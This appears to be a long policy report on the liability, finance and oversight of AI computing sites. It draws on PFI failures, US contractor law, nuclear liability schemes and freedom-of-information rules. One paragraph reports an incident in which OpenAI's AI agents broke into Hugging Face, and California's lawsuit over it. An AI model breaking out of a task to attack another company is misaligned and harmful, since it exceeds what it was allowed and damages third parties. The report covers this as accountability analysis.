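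Shavell thought insurers could check equipment more easily than behaviour. He gave the example of a nuclear plant whose insurer can't tell how well the plant trains its operators. An insurer of a computing centre could confirm that the doors lock and the disks are encrypted, but would struggle to judge how carefully staff screen customers.

A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can shut out companies with low assets whose work would be worthwhile. In the example, a company able to pay the €100 million expected cost of its activity might not own €10 billion. Very few companies do, and those are mostly the large technology firms whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

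The law can also make a company's shareholders or parent company liable, which works if they have money and can control what the company does. Prosecutors can charge managers personally, as they did after the Morandi Bridge collapsed. Regulators can order precautions directly, however little money the company has, but they have to know which ones to order.

Partnerships already use some of these tools. Builders often provide a parent company guarantee, in which a richer company in the same group promises to meet the builder's obligations. Public bodies also ask for performance bonds, in which a bank or insurer promises to pay a fixed sum if the contractor fails. PFI contracts usually require the project company to insure against claims by outsiders.

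These arrangements protect the public body better than they protect outsiders. A guarantee or a bond normally pays the other party to the contract, not a hospital whose computers someone attacked with a stolen model. Liability insurance covers outsiders, but only up to a limit. Insurers are also wary of the largest cyber risks. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude the most severe losses from state-backed attacks. That exclusion matters because foreign governments are among those most likely to steal a powerful model.

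### Can lenders supply the discipline?

Defenders of private finance reply that lenders will watch the company even if its shareholders have little to lose. Before lending, these lenders hire technical advisers to study the design, the budget and the builder. During construction, the advisers typically confirm that the builder has reached each stage before the lenders release more money.

But lenders can lose nothing even when outsiders are harmed. Suppose a site costs €4 billion and lenders supplied €3.4 billion of that. Thieves copy a customer's model and use it to do €10 billion of harm, while the site keeps running. Lenders usually hold security over the site, so they collect before the victims do. If the site sold for €3.4 billion, the lenders would recover everything and the victims would get nothing from the sale.

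Ranking secured lenders ahead of victims also gives shareholders a reason to borrow heavily, because victims can't reach assets the company has pledged as collateral. A law that ranked victims first would give lenders a reason to care about harm to outsiders. But lenders would probably charge more interest, which would leave shareholders with less profit to protect and perhaps less reason to be careful.

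Lenders have an obvious reason to prevent a building from failing, so their discipline should work best on site safety. Two British failures test this expectation.

### Metronet

Metronet's two companies took over the maintenance and renewal of nine London Underground lines in 2003, under 30-year contracts. Five firms, including the builder Balfour Beatty and the train maker Bombardier, owned Metronet in equal shares. The government expected the shareholders and lenders to find and fix problems.

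The lenders had little to lose, because Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had guaranteed 95% of Metronet's debt. According to the National Audit Office's *The failure of Metronet* (2009), the banks had lent £627 million, of which only £31 million was at risk. They earned an estimated £19 million in fees and £11 million in interest margins. They tracked how fast Metronet spent money but did not closely compare its spending with the work it finished. In 2005 they also let Metronet skip a yearly review by the PPP Arbiter, an independent official who decided which extra costs the public should cover. The review would probably have exposed Metronet's poor performance.

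Metronet's five shareholders had £350 million at stake, but the company had also guaranteed them its largest subcontracts. A shareholder that overcharged Metronet kept all the extra income and bore only a fifth of the cost to shareholders. All five had to agree on major decisions, and Metronet's managers couldn't get reliable cost figures from them.

In July 2007 Metronet ran out of money. London Underground had to honour its guarantee, and the Department for Transport gave it £1.7 billion to do this. Much of that money had paid for useful work, so taxpayers lost less, between £170 million and £410 million. MPs concluded that the department carried most of the risk of failure, although it hadn't signed the contracts and had few powers over Metronet, Local Government Lawyer reported. The Public Accounts Committee's *Committee publishes report on failure of Metronet* (2010) criticised the department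 for ignoring a 2004 warning from the National Audit Office against hands-off oversight.

Safety-critical work had fallen behind before Metronet ran out of money. By March 2006 it had renewed 44 km of track instead of the planned 69 km, despite spending at the planned rate. After the failure, London Underground and the administrator, who ran Metronet's two companies during their insolvency, slowed the work further. One company renewed about 5 km of track in 11 months, compared with more than 12 km the year before. The slowdown was defensible because the track could still meet its condition target. But a public body was now making the decision with public money, and the government could not have withdrawn because the trains had to keep running.

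### Carillion

Carillion, a British construction and services company, collapsed on 15 January 2018 with about 420 public contracts. It was building two PFI hospitals, the Royal Liverpool and the Midland Metropolitan near Birmingham. The lenders to these projects had no 95% guarantee, but they still missed serious faults.

Shareholders agreed to put £57 million into the two project companies for Carillion's PFI hospitals, lenders £395 million and the government £215 million. The technical advisers' reports, which determined when the investors paid, tracked progress against the plan and gave no assurance about the design, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the rescue of Carillion's PFI hospital contracts* (2020). During 2017 Carillion investigated cracks in the Royal Liverpool's beams while construction continued around them, and it still expected to finish the hospital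 within months.

After Carillion collapsed, the project company hired the engineering firm Arup to check the structure. Arup found that it needed major strengthening in several places, so the new builder had to strip out fittings and heavy equipment across three floors. Later checks found shortcomings in the internal fire protection and the fire safety of the cladding. A Carillion subsidiary produced the design, according to The Construction Index's *Construction costs have doubled on Carillion’s PFI hospitals*. Some of those involved told the National Audit Office that Carillion's price may have been too low to meet the specification.

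The project companies were supposed to replace Carillion and continue the work, but they had very little spare money. The government refused to rescue them, because that would have led other investors to expect the same. It looked for new private investors, but none would accept the risk of undiscovered faults in Carillion's work. The health trusts therefore ended the contracts and finished the hospitals with public money.

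By January 2020 the investors, their insurers and Carillion had lost at least £603 million. The contracts had protected the public sector from most of the extra cost, and it expected to pay only about 1% more than planned. Its main avoidable expense was £42 million to the lenders for the Royal Liverpool hospital project. Officials had agreed the sum using an estimate of the remaining costs from the project company, the lenders and their advisers. Four months later the estimate had risen enough that the contract would have required no payment.

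Other risks did return to the state, as they had with Metronet:

| Risk | Metronet | Carillion's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the lenders | The state paid 95% | The state paid £42 million for one hospital and nothing for the other |
| Wasted or faulty work already done | Shared between shareholders, lenders and taxpayers | Mostly investors, insurers and Carillion |
| Faults found later | The state | The state |
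| Delay | Passengers | Patients |

The Royal Liverpool hospital opened in 2022, more than five years late, and the Midland Metropolitan in 2024, six years late. Sasse, in *Carillion's failed hospitals show need for outsourcing reform*, accepted that Carillion had borne the financial loss but blamed the long delay on avoidable failures in government outsourcing. Making investors bear their losses may have lengthened the delay. The local health trust believed that a rescue could have finished the Midland Metropolitan 18 months sooner.

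Carillion's services, such as cleaning, catering and maintenance in hospitals, schools and prisons, fared much better. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018) reports that the government gave the official liquidator £150 million to keep staff working, and expected to lose £148 million of it. On the hospital sites, public money paid to keep key staff, secure the buildings and run water through the pipes to stop bacteria building up.

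Protections that public bodies had arranged in advance generally worked. Where Carillion had a joint venture partner on a construction project, the partner usually had to finish the job. Leeds City Council, which hired Carillion after the company's first profit warning, insisted on a performance bond from another company. A guarantee from Carillion itself would have been worthless, because the parent company failed.

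If the company running a computing centre became insolvent, somebody would have to keep paying the guards and security engineers while its customers' models were still on the machines. This would be more urgent than securing a half-built hospital, because an abandoned data centre could leak its most dangerous contents within hours. Creditors would want a quick sale, possibly to a buyer that the public partner would have rejected. The EU's gigafactories would be easier to let fail than the London Underground, because EuroHPC JU pays only for computing time it receives, but it would still be unclear who would guard a failed site.

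### When the contractor was following orders

Even a company with plenty of money may not have to pay for harm if the law protects it because it was working for the state. The United States has the most developed rules on this, and its Supreme Court decided two important cases in 2026.

The basic rule comes from *Yearsley* (1940). The federal government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Court held that the company wasn't liable, because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

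*Boyle* (1988) applied similar reasoning to equipment. A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Court held that state law can't make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment matched them;
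3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026, GEO, which ran an immigration detention centre, tried to use *Yearsley* to avoid a trial. Detainees had sued over being made to clean the building without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and over voluntary work that paid a dollar a day. The opinion, available from FindLaw, treats *Yearsley* as a defence, not an immunity. A contractor can argue at trial that it lawfully did what the government asked, but it has no right to avoid the trial and usually can't appeal until the case is over. The lower court had found that the government's contract didn't require GEO's work rules.

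The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) concerned a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor. The army had approved him for employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. Fluor's contract required it to supervise him, and base rules required escorts to keep him in constant view outside his workplace. Army investigators found that he built the bomb with tools that Fluor had let him borrow, though he didn't need them for his job, and that he went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. He killed five people and wounded 17.

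Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries, sued Fluor for negligence. The Court voted six to three to let his claim continue, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. The dissenters argued that a trial would draw judges into military decisions, including the army's decision to let Nayeb work there, and could expose sensitive documents.

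The Court repeated an example from *Boyle* that applies well to data centres. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and the law. A loosely written contract therefore gives a contractor more room to cut costs but less protection in court than a detailed one. Under a detailed contract, victims may have nobody to sue, because the contractor may be protected and the federal government is usually immune from claims about its own policy choices.

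The table applies these rules to a company that runs an AI site for a US federal agency.

| What happens | Does the company have a defence? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lawfully orders it to release a model, and criminals misuse the model | Yes, under *Yearsley* | The victims |
| Its equipment follows the agency's detailed design, it warns of a weakness, and thieves exploit that weakness | Possibly, if courts extend *Boyle* beyond military equipment | The victims |
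| The contract specifies only computing hours, and the company chooses weak access controls | Probably not | The company, up to its assets |
| A technician whom the agency vetted copies a model while the company neglects its supervision duties | Probably not, after *Hencely* | The company, up to its assets |

Even if a company loses the defence, a victim would still have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when a thief and several other people acted in between. A private developer that leases federal land for its own data centre would rarely have the defence, because it isn't doing the government's work.

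Contractors can also ask the government to bear the cost. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence firms would reconsider their prices. Under its standard laboratory contracts, the Department of Energy generally reimburses the contractor for claims by outsiders, unless the contractor's managers acted in bad faith or showed serious misjudgement. If those terms applied to a laboratory in the Genesis Mission, taxpayers could pay for harm that the laboratory's contractor had carelessly caused.

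Congress could also restore the protection Fluor lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress has already shielded from lawsuits the contractors that helped test atomic weapons.

### The nuclear bargain

In the 1950s American companies didn't want to build nuclear power plants, because an accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only part of the harm. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what they could owe while guaranteeing some money for victims. It has renewed the law several times since, most recently in 2024. For commercial reactors, compensation comes in layers:

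1. The operator buys private insurance, currently $500 million for each large site.
2. If the harm is greater, all the country's reactor operators contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they own, wherever the accident happened.
3. Together these provide about $16 billion. Nobody in the industry owes more than that, though Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

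Victims of a nuclear accident don't have to prove negligence if the regulator classes the accident as extraordinary. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

Because of the shared layer, each operator can lose money through another's carelessness, so operators have a reason to check on each other. They can also judge how well a plant trains its staff better than an ordinary insurer can, which was the difficulty in Shavell's example. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. Fear of stricter regulation was probably at least as important a motive as the risk of shared losses.

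For the Department of Energy's nuclear contractors, the government itself promises to pay for a nuclear accident, up to a similar limit, even if the contractor was grossly negligent. It reimbursed the companies that had run Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, for their settlement with the plant's neighbours. Victims can count on the money being there, but the contractor has little of its own money at risk. Congress partly corrected this in 1988 by letting the department fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules, though fines on non-profit contractors can't exceed the fees they earn.

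Price-Anderson covers only nuclear harm, so it wouldn't apply if someone stole an AI model from Idaho National Laboratory. A similar scheme for AI sites would make it harder to establish where the harm came from. Investigators can usually trace a radiation leak to a plant, but a model used in an attack might have come from its developer, a cloud company or any site where it ran. There are also far fewer AI sites than nuclear plants to share the cost. If the EU's seven gigafactories had to cover €10 billion between them, each would owe about €1.4 billion, roughly a third of what it costs to build one. To be useful, the scheme would have to include cloud companies and developers.

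Another American law, Public Law 85-804, lets the president authorize agencies to cover their contractors for unusually hazardous risks. An agency could use it for a defence AI site without waiting for Congress to write a new scheme. That would protect the contractor and its victims, but it would recreate the weakness Congress tried to fix in 1988 unless the agency kept the right to recover money from a careless contractor.

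### Liability for AI today

No comparable scheme exists for AI, so American courts are using general law to work out who pays. In the most prominent case, reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

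Foreseeability matters because companies don't normally have to pay for accidents that nobody could have expected. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", which will make it harder for any developer to argue that a similar incident came as a surprise. OpenAI can also raise far more money than a typical project company, so the judgment-proof problem is less serious here than it would be if the agents had belonged to a start-up with €20 million.

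California is suing the developer, not the owners of the computers the agents ran on. If the same thing happened at a partly public computing centre, its owners would probably argue that they had only supplied the machines. Working for the federal government wouldn't automatically protect a company from a state, either. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies unless a federal law prevents it. A developer running a test on a federal agency's orders could still invoke *Yearsley* as a defence, but only for what the agency had lawfully authorised. It would be hard to show that an agency had authorised agents to leave a test and attack another company.

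*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals that Congress is considering. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would spare victims some of the uncertainty that California faces. But Shavell's argument implies that it would do little to change the behaviour of a developer with few assets, unless the law also required insurance or regulators imposed precautions. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A bill that Anthropic circulated in October would override some of them, but the company has said it will rewrite that wording, so the bill's effect on lawsuits like California's is unclear.

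The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume this in some complicated cases. The European Commission has dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI.

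The directive gives little protection to someone harmed by a model stolen from a gigafactory. The developer may not have put the model on the market yet, and a site that only rents out chips isn't its manufacturer. The victim would have to sue the site's operator for negligence under national law. Even if they won, the operator might be unable to pay.

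## What auditors and the public can see

To win that lawsuit, the victim would need the operator's records of who entered the building, which alarms went off and how the staff responded. A court can order the operator to hand them over, but only once someone has sued. There are four other ways to find out whether a site is safe before it fails, which legislators designed mainly with public bodies in mind.

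| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | Where a private company weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary question | Members of parliament | What the minister knows | The minister may not have the information, or may treat it as a commercial secret |
| Freedom-of-information request | Anyone | Documents that a public body holds | The company usually has no duty to answer, and the public body can withhold its secrets |
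| Audit office | Auditors, who report to parliament | The public body's books and some contractors' documents | Access may cover only records about money |
| Published contract | Anyone | The terms of the deal | Officials can black out sensitive clauses |

### Questions in parliament

A minister can pass on only what the company has told the government. In Britain, for example, the government said that a data centre at Cambois in Northumberland, part of an AI Growth Zone, would create 4,000 jobs. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, asked for the source. According to Foxglove (2026), a campaign group that challenges large technology companies, the government replied that the figure came from the county council.

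Foxglove then filed freedom-of-information requests, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that the developer had supplied the estimate. The blogger EuropeanPowell (2026) adds in *Zoned by the Applicants* that the department reused the figure for South Wales and scaled it down for a zone in Scotland.

Suppose an MP asked instead whether anyone had broken into the data centre's network. Unless a law or a contract required the developer to report break-ins to the department, the minister could truthfully reply that the department didn't know. A parliamentary committee can invite the company's executives to answer in person, but it can't do that for every site every year.

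### Freedom-of-information requests

Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for information it holds. The Act covers a company only if public bodies own all of it, so a project company with one private shareholder is not covered. It also covers documents that a contractor holds on an authority's behalf, but whether a document qualifies often depends on the contract. Ministers can extend the law to contractors. Scotland used a similar power in 2016 to cover the companies that run its private prisons.

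A public body that has the document can still refuse to release it if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests and the public interest in disclosure doesn't outweigh the harm. Councils have made similar arguments about their accounts, which people can inspect under a separate law. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a test in which volunteers asked nearly 50 British local authorities for documents about consultants on large property deals. Many officials didn't respond or sent heavily redacted pages, often arguing that disclosure could cost them or their business partners money.

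American law gives companies more protection. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers agencies, not their contractors. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that it didn't cover the files of a privately run, government-funded study, because the agency had never obtained them. In 2019 the Court allowed agencies to withhold business information that a company keeps private and has handed over under an assurance of privacy, without showing that disclosure would do serious harm. An official who promises a data centre developer confidentiality therefore makes it easier for the agency to refuse later requests for the developer's information.

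EuroHPC JU has to follow the EU's rules on access to documents. It can refuse a request if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an audit, unless there is an overriding public interest. Both exceptions could apply to the audit reports that the gigafactories must submit each January.

Environmental information is easier to get. In Britain and the EU, an authority can't use commercial confidentiality to withhold information about emissions. Neighbours could therefore obtain any figures an authority holds on pollution from a data centre's diesel generators. No similar rule covers information about a break-in or a stolen model.

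Freedom of information requests also work well when the state itself makes the decision. Planning authorities keep files on every large building, whoever owns it. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that the property data firm Search Acumen used a request to compare planning activity before and after the zones were set up. In South Oxfordshire, which includes the Culham zone, it found five relevant permissions in 2024 and one in 2025, the year the zone began.

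### How far an auditor can follow the money

Audit offices can see more than the public can. In Britain, a 2003 order lets the head of the National Audit Office see documents held by many government contractors when he or she audits departments' accounts. In the United States, a standard clause in many federal contracts lets GAO examine a contractor's records that relate directly to transactions under the contract. The EU's financial rules require anyone who receives EU money to give the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, access.

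These rights apply to what public money pays for, so their value for safety depends on what the government bought. If a contract pays for computing hours, auditors can check the log of hours, but they would have a weaker claim to the log of who entered the server hall unless the contract made controlled access part of the service. Where a company receives land or a grid connection instead of payments, as in most of Britain's growth zones, auditors may be able to examine only the government's side of the deal.

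Auditors also tend to report late. The National Audit Office published its main findings on Metronet two years after the company failed, and the department had ignored its earlier warning.

### What audits of private finance found

Under PFI, project companies were supposed to monitor themselves. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025) concluded that they rarely did. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, told the committee that PFI had clearly not been self-monitoring and that public bodies needed to manage the contracts.

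The National Audit Office, in its 2025 lessons on private finance, advised public bodies to secure access to the data they need to check a company's performance. It also cited a 2023 review that found some investors keep very few staff and rely on subcontractors to deal with maintenance problems. In those cases the project company may not have the safety records, and the public body would need a right of access to the subcontractor's records.

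Some public bodies may not have a usable copy of their own contract, and officials can't enforce a fire-safety clause they can't find. Affinitext, which sells contract software and so has a commercial interest, told the Public Accounts Committee that contracts were harder to manage when they were missing, undigitised or unsearchable.

The Treasury publishes data on PFI contracts. In March 2024 there were 665, for assets worth £50 billion, and public bodies still owed £136 billion in yearly charges. No central body monitors other kinds of private finance in the same way. In 2021 the government's infrastructure authority abandoned an evaluation of PFI because it lacked data on what the private companies had done and on what public delivery would have achieved. Without that data, no one can calculate whether PFI buildings have been safer than publicly delivered ones.

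The committee recommended a public database of privately financed projects. The minimum contents include each project's value, contract length, business case and expected returns to investors, subject to commercial sensitivity. They don't include inspection results or the condition of the building, though the government could add these.

Missing records are most obvious when a contract ends and the public body takes the building back. In a 2020 National Audit Office survey of public bodies with PFI contracts, about a quarter of respondents said their contracts did not cover how, or in what condition, the company should return the assets. The review also warned that public bodies knew too little about the condition of their buildings. Half of the remaining contracts end within a decade. In Stoke-on-Trent, where schools were in unacceptable condition, NISTA helped secure a £30 million improvement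 fund from the private partner.

The European Court of Auditors examined 12 EU-funded partnerships for roads and information technology in France, Greece, Ireland and Spain in 2018 and found that they were poorly prepared. For most of the projects, governments had chosen a partnership without first comparing it with the alternatives. Seven of the nine finished projects were late, one of them by 52 months, and five motorways needed almost €1.5 billion of extra public money. The auditors advised governments not to use partnerships more widely until they had fixed these problems.

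These reviews mainly cover cost, delay and value for money. They contain no accident rates and do not compare safety under public and private finance. They are only indirectly relevant to safety, because a building in unknown condition may be dangerous and a public body that relies on a company's own reports may not find out. The Treasury and NISTA committed to having a clerk of works monitor construction, which responds to the kind of failure found in Edinburgh. On quality more generally, the National Audit Office cited OECD research that found no evidence of better infrastructure from private finance in advanced economies, although partnerships usually finished on time and on budget.

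The findings about self-monitoring and missing data apply well to AI sites because they concern the contract, not the type of building. The problem of returning assets applies differently, because EuroHPC JU won't take the gigafactories back. Its framework contracts last only six and a half years, while the sites may operate for decades. Its right to yearly audit reports will probably end with the contracts unless they provide otherwise.

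### Keeping debt out of the accounts

Governments have sometimes chosen private finance because it can keep a project's debt out of the public debt figures. Suppose a government needs €1 billion for a site. If it borrows at 3% and repays in equal instalments over 25 years, it pays about €57 million a year, and its debt immediately rises by €1 billion. If a project company raises the money at 6%, the equivalent payment is about €78 million a year, or €520 million more over the contract. But if statisticians count the company's debt as private, public debt doesn't rise when construction starts.

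Britain's independent budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, uses the term "fiscal illusion" for accounts that don't reflect what the government has committed itself to pay. According to the Public Accounts Committee, the Treasury's wish to keep assets off its balance sheet was a major reason for private finance decisions. The Treasury now says that accounting treatment should not decide which model a government body chooses.

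How a project company's debt is classified affects safety because statisticians look at who bears the risks and who controls the company. If a government keeps strong powers over the company, the company's debt may count as public. In 2015 Britain's statistics office put the company behind a new road around Aberdeen in the public accounts, partly because of the Scottish Government's control over it. Scottish officials then cut the public sector's stake and powers in the companies behind a programme of schools and health centres so that those companies' debt would still count as private.

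In this way, accounting rules can determine who controls a project before anyone has discussed which powers safety requires. But a government can protect safety without running the company. Statisticians look mainly at control over the company's general policy, so a narrow right to inspect a building or see incident reports probably wouldn't change how they classify the debt. None of the audit reviews found that a government had dropped a safety right for accounting reasons. The more likely danger is that officials accept a standard model with few public rights and don't ask what is missing.

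### South Korea's 29%

A legal threshold also mattered for South Korea's computing centre. The ministry cut the public stake from 51% to below 30%, which ruled out designation as a public institution, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. Asia Business Daily's *Institutions Holding Their Breath* reports that designation brings strong control by the finance ministry and significantly reduces an institution's autonomy. Private partners therefore have a reason to avoid it.

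The rule comes from the *Public Agencies Management Act* (2007). The finance minister may designate a company in which the government, alone or with other public institutions, owns:

1. at least 50% of the shares; or
2. at least 30%, if it also has practical control over the company's policies, for example through the power to appoint executives.

The Korean text of the law, *공공기관의 운영에 관한 법률* (2014), contains the same thresholds. The public side's investment is 4 billion won short of the 120 billion needed to reach 30%. Below 30%, control doesn't count under the shareholding test, so the company would not qualify even if the shareholders' agreement gave the state a veto over every major decision.

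Designation is possible under a separate test, despite the report that it is not. The minister may designate an organisation that gets more than half of its revenue from government support. The government plans to direct publicly funded AI projects to the centre, but ordinary purchases of computing time probably don't count as support under the Act, which is concerned with grants and with work or monopolies that the law assigns to an organisation. The centre is therefore unlikely to meet this test unless it comes to depend on subsidies.

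A designated institution must publish far more than an ordinary company. The table compares the final plan with the original 51% plan, under which the minister could have designated the company.

| Record | If designated under the 51% plan | With a 29% public stake |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The company publishes them | The company publishes audited accounts under general company law |
| Board minutes | The company publishes them, without business secrets | No duty to publish |
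| Findings of official audits, and the company's response | The company publishes them | No duty to publish |
| Information requests from the public | The company must answer | Only the ministry and other public shareholders must answer, for documents they hold |
| Audit by the state's Board of Audit and Inspection | The board must audit the accounts | The board may choose to audit the accounts |

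Korea's state auditors haven't lost all access, because the law on the Board of Audit and Inspection lets them examine companies with a smaller public stake. But they have to choose to do so, and they could examine spending more easily than security. The public has lost the routine publication of audit findings and board minutes, where a safety dispute might have appeared. Even for designated institutions, the responsible minister can withhold items for national security after consulting the finance minister.

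The public can still ask the ministry for the shareholders' agreement, because the *Official Information Disclosure Act* applies to public institutions, including the ministry. The ministry can withhold a company's business secrets, but that exemption doesn't cover information that people need to protect their lives or health from a company's activities. A request for the agreement's safety terms would therefore be more likely to succeed than one for its prices.

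Kim (2026) argues in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* that the ministry could publish the agreement's main governance terms without waiting for a request, and that this wouldn't reveal suppliers' prices or sensitive operating details.

A right to see records is of little use if the company doesn't keep them. In *A Study on the Necessity of Records Management for Subsidiaries*, Kang and Chang (2025) argue that the law should require companies owned by Korean public institutions to manage their records properly. These companies are legally independent but often carry out public policy. The computing centre has an even weaker public connection than they do. If it deleted its access logs after three months and a customer discovered a theft after six, no auditor could reconstruct what had happened.

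### Fires that everyone can see

South Korea has also had a serious failure at a data centre that the state ran itself. In September 2025 a spark from a lithium-ion battery started a fire at the centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries away from the computers. The fire stopped 709 government systems, and full recovery took 95 days. The president ordered a review two days after the fire began, and in February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee published its findings in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), which gives a timeline, a diagnosis of what went wrong and a list of reforms.

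That fire happened under public ownership, but private companies have faced similar scrutiny. In October 2022 a battery fire at a private data centre near Seoul took down Kakao, the country's main messaging service, for days. The ministry investigated and published the causes, and members of parliament questioned Kakao's founder. When millions of people notice a failure, the government can usually get an explanation, whether the data centre is public or private.

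Ownership and disclosure rules matter more for system safety than for site safety, because the theft of a model may cause no smoke, outage or injury that would prompt questions.

### Who met ministers about Britain's growth zones

Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) is the most detailed study so far of how the British government developed its AI Growth Zones. The anti-corruption group examined meetings between July 2024 and June 2026 and found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to make those groups' areas growth zones. Neither ministers nor the most senior officials met any environmental groups.

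Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), which summarises an article in The Guardian, reports that the group filed 40 requests with 18 government bodies over 12 months to get this information. According to EuropeanPowell, who advised on the study, the minutes of a meeting with the data centre company Nscale were heavily redacted. The response to another request showed that the "up to £20 billion" of investment announced for the north-east zone was an estimate of what it would cost to use the site's electricity supply, not money that companies had committed.

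The government told The Guardian that data centres should benefit the communities that host them and that it welcomes environmental groups' views. It has also said that it consulted such groups, but *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026) found no evidence of this. Ministers have good reasons to meet the companies that will pay for the sites, so a high share of business meetings doesn't prove improper influence. Spotlight on Corruption is also campaigning for a pause on new data centres, but its figures do show that policymakers heard mostly from business.

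The study is about access to ministers and environmental harm, and its main recommendations don't cover stolen or dangerous models. Its finding most relevant to safety is that the government had not published national environmental and social impact assessments almost two years after announcing the zones. Officials know how to do those assessments and can publish them without helping anyone steal a model, so the public is even less likely to see an assessment of how well the sites protect the models on them.

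In November 2026 the government announced a Data Centre Covenant, under which large data centres must pass five tests to get help with planning and electricity. *Completely lacking in teeth* (Alexander, 2026) lists the tests as lower electricity bills, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and national security, and quotes a campaigner who calls the covenant toothless. The national security test could cover protection against theft, but officials could judge that privately, and the public would learn only that the site had passed.

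### Agreements not to talk

Some public bodies promise secrecy before a project exists. The Tom's Hardware article *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports that American developers often negotiate with local governments under non-disclosure agreements, which forbid officials to reveal what they learn. Residents question why officials need to sign them. Developers argue that the agreements help them avoid breaking insider trading rules, since news of a huge new site could move a listed company's share price. A developer may also want to buy land before its owners learn who is buying and raise the price.

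Neither reason applies once the company has announced the project and bought the land, so neither can justify keeping the plans for fire safety, water or backup power secret for the life of the site. An agreement with an end date would protect the negotiations and still let residents see these plans before the council voted.

Without such a limit, a local government can end up defending the company against its own residents. In 2021 The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, sued to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city gave up after about a year. Its records showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

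Public bodies sometimes want secrecy themselves. *A Scottish Government agency held talks with developers* (Dobson, 2026) reports on emails in which, before anyone had signed a secrecy agreement, the Scottish Government's international arm asked for talks about data centres to stay private. Officials competing for investment or expecting protests would still have reasons to avoid publicity if the public sector delivered projects without private partners.

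### When secrecy protects people

Some information about an AI site should stay secret, because a thief could use a guard rota, a map of the network or a list of unrepaired weaknesses. Publishing a full security audit could help bring about the theft it was meant to prevent. The likely attackers include foreign intelligence services, which have the time to combine many small details from different documents.

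The security argument for secrecy is weaker for information about whether people are doing their jobs. An attacker gains very little from learning who inspects a site, how often, who receives the results, or whether the operator repaired last year's faults on time. A member of parliament needs these facts to hold a minister to account.

Commercial secrecy and security secrecy also protect different people. Keeping a price list secret protects the company from its competitors, while keeping a network map secret protects anyone a stolen model could harm. A company that can label its own documents may call an embarrassing failure a security matter, so someone independent has to be able to read the full document and overrule the label. In Britain, the Information Commissioner can do this for documents that public authorities hold. Usually nobody can do it for a private operator's files, just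 as nobody outside Anthropic and METR could check the company's redactions to METR's report.

European law already separates what the authorities see from what the public sees. Under NIS2, a large data centre operator must warn the national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, give more details within 72 hours and send a final report within a month. The authority can inform the public if people need to know. These reporting rules apply to public, private and partly private operators, so they are probably the strongest existing route for learning about a theft from a gigafactory. But they depend on the operator noticing the theft, and the report needn't reach the public body that pays for the site.

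The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes a step further by publishing some results of its security tests without describing the weaknesses. It stages mock attacks on power plants and keeps the details secret, but its yearly public report to Congress includes how many exercises it ran and how often a plant's defences failed.

EuroHPC JU could do the same with the seven gigafactories. If specialists tried to break into each site three times a year, EuroHPC JU could publish the combined result of the 21 attempts. If it reported that the operators had missed six of them, parliaments would know that the sites had a serious problem, but a thief would not learn which one to attack.

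## Who can order an unsafe project to stop

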